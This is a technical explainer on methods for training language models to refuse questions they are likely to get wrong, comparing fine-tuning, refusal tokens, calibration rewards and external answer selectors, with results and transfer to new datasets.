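Training may teach a model to refuse the right questions when prompting doesn't. The usual method is to ask the model many questions with known answers, grade its responses, and train it to admit uncertainty on the questions it got wrong. *R-Tuning* (Zhang et al., 2024) is an early example. This is meant to teach the model to recognize its own ignorance, but it may instead learn which questions look difficult.

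Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions with the scoring rule in the prompt. The training examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and gave an answer if the model's adjusted P(True) was above the stated threshold and a refusal otherwise.

The model did not learn a general rule. It answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75, another threshold absent from training, it answered 1% and did no better than refusing everything. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 it still did no better than refusing everything.

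The learned refusals also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", coverage at 0.75 rose to over 90% for both versions, from 1% for the first and 5% for the one trained on four thresholds. The first version chose which questions to refuse no better than a rule based on how often other models got them right. Moon concludes that it had learned which questions are generally difficult, which is different from self-knowledge.

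The same training worked better for Qwen2.5-7B, bringing it above the score for refusing everything at 0.75. Labels based on the model's own answers worked better than labels from another model. The experiment used a single training run and 500 questions, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state confidence that matched its adjusted P(True). In two of three training runs, the model learned to say 29% for almost every answer. This greatly reduced its overconfidence and improved its Brier score, but it did not produce useful refusals, because a user who accepted only answers with at least 75% confidence would have received none.

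### Refusal tokens

Fine-tuning normally sets how readily a model refuses, so changing that requires retraining. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) avoids the retraining by adding a special token to the start of every training response, one kind for refusals and another for answers. The trained model assigns the refusal token a probability before it writes anything else. A program can insert that token whenever its probability is above a chosen threshold, and the model then usually writes a refusal.

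Researchers trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 examples of refusals. For some versions, they added about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble questions the model should refuse but have proper answers. Lowering the threshold for refusing increased both recall and over-refusal, as does raising the confidence required to answer. When training included contrast examples, the version with refusal tokens had a better trade-off between recall and over-refusal than the version without the tokens.

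The probability of a refusal token isn't the probability that an answer would be wrong, because the training labels came from categories fixed in advance, such as incomplete questions and requests the model can't carry out, regardless of what Llama knew. One category was safety, so the overall results mix policy refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge. Jain and colleagues also trained a separate token for each category, which lets a developer adjust the two kinds of refusal independently.

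They describe choosing a threshold as calibrating refusals, but this only sets the refusal rate. ECE would measure whether the token's probability matches how often a refusal is warranted. Refusal scores also depend on the mix of test questions. The model should refuse 1,000 of the 1,379 questions in the main test, so refusing every question gives a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1 and a refusal F1 of 0.84.

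### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning lets a model try different responses and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence it states has no effect on the reward. A developer can change this by subtracting the squared error of the confidence, which is the Brier score of a single answer:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q-y)^2$$

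Here $q$ is the stated confidence, and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the answer has a real chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is 0 only when the stated confidence equals the real chance, and the first is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true chance. Damani, Puri and colleagues used this reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They report that it improved calibration without lowering accuracy, including on datasets outside the training data, while ordinary rewards for correctness made calibration worse. SaySelf, an earlier method, combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on written self-reflection, according to Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

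This reward is closely related to rewards for refusing. Suppose a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and a refusal 0, so that answering pays when the chance of being right is above $t$. If a model answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above $t$, its average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = yq - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[y-(q-y)^2\Bigr]$$

This is half the calibration reward, so in principle, training a model to refuse correctly at every threshold rewards the same behaviour as training it to state calibrated confidence. The derivation assumes that the model's refusals follow its stated confidence, which was not true of the small Qwen models in the answer-or-pass test. Calibration rewards may therefore improve a model's stated confidence without changing which questions it refuses, unless a program applies a threshold to that confidence.

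### Training the model or checking its answers

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches in Qwen3-14B. In one, they used the threshold reward above to train the model to answer or say "IDK" ("I don't know"). In the other, they left the model unchanged and fine-tuned a separate copy, the selector, on 8,000 graded answers to estimate how likely an answer was to be right. A program then showed the answer only if the selector's estimate, after calibration on another 500 questions, was above the threshold.

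The table gives results averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The test used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions.

| Method | Coverage | Share of answers wrong | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward uses the stated threshold | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward always uses 0.75 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
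| Original P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Original P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | Undefined | 0 |

Calibration alone improved decisions based on the original P(True). It left the ranking of the answers unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.779, but reduced the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189. The thresholds then corresponded roughly to the actual probability that an answer was correct, and the mean reward rose from negative to positive. Better calibration helped refusals here because the program applied the thresholds without adjusting them for miscalibration.

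The selector also improved the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.852 and a Brier score of 0.154. It showed about as many wrong answers as the calibrated P(True) (4.5 per 100 questions, against 4.6) and many more right ones (26.4, against 15.6). Both methods judged the same set of answers, so refusal recall stayed about the same while precision rose and over-refusal fell. Terven and colleagues give no ECE, so it is unclear how much of the Brier improvement came from calibration.

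Reinforcement learning also made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did, but changing the threshold had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points when the training reward depended on the stated threshold and by 2.2 points when the reward did not. The difference in mean reward between these two versions varied so much across three training runs that it could be due to chance.

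Terven and colleagues point to a possible cause. Their training method compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. If all the responses are answers, each loses the same amount $t$, which cancels out in the comparison. The model can therefore learn from the threshold only when its responses to a question include both answers and refusals.

The comparison used one model, the two approaches had different training data and budgets, and the selector needs an extra step for every answer, so the result doesn't show that selectors are better in general. Moon cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained for one fixed penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high.

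### New datasets

Gains from these methods often shrink on questions unlike those used to develop them. Zong and colleagues tested their prompts on 15 combinations of model and dataset. Refusal recall rose in all 15 when they added the reward and rose again when they added the principles. But under the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's recall was only 0.28 on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 0.64 on PopQA, an easier set, and its ECE was 0.41 instead of 0.10. Its refusal precision on SimpleQA Verified was 0.93, but random refusals would have scored about 0.89, because it got 89% of the forced answers wrong.

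Terven and colleagues applied their selector, without recalibrating it, to 500 questions from NQ-Open, which is based on Google searches. The selector's mean reward was higher than that of the original P(True) but still below 0, so refusing every question would have scored higher. It still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its probabilities transferred less well. At the 0.65 threshold, it showed only answers that it estimated had more than a 65% chance of being right, but only 54% of them were right, compared with 84% on TriviaQA. Some of the apparent errors were valid answers missing from the reference list, but correcting the ones the team found in a partial review did not bring the mean reward clearly above 0.

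Moon saw a similar failure with the external threshold on P(True). After calibration on TriviaQA, the model answered 29% of PopQA questions at a threshold of 0.75 and did worse than if it had refused them all. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the model too cautious, which did less harm.

A developer can recalibrate with graded answers to the new kind of question, and may not need many. In Moon's tests with OLMo 3, after calibration on 100 graded trivia questions, decisions based on P(True) at a threshold of 0.75 were worse than refusing everything, but they were better after calibration on 200.
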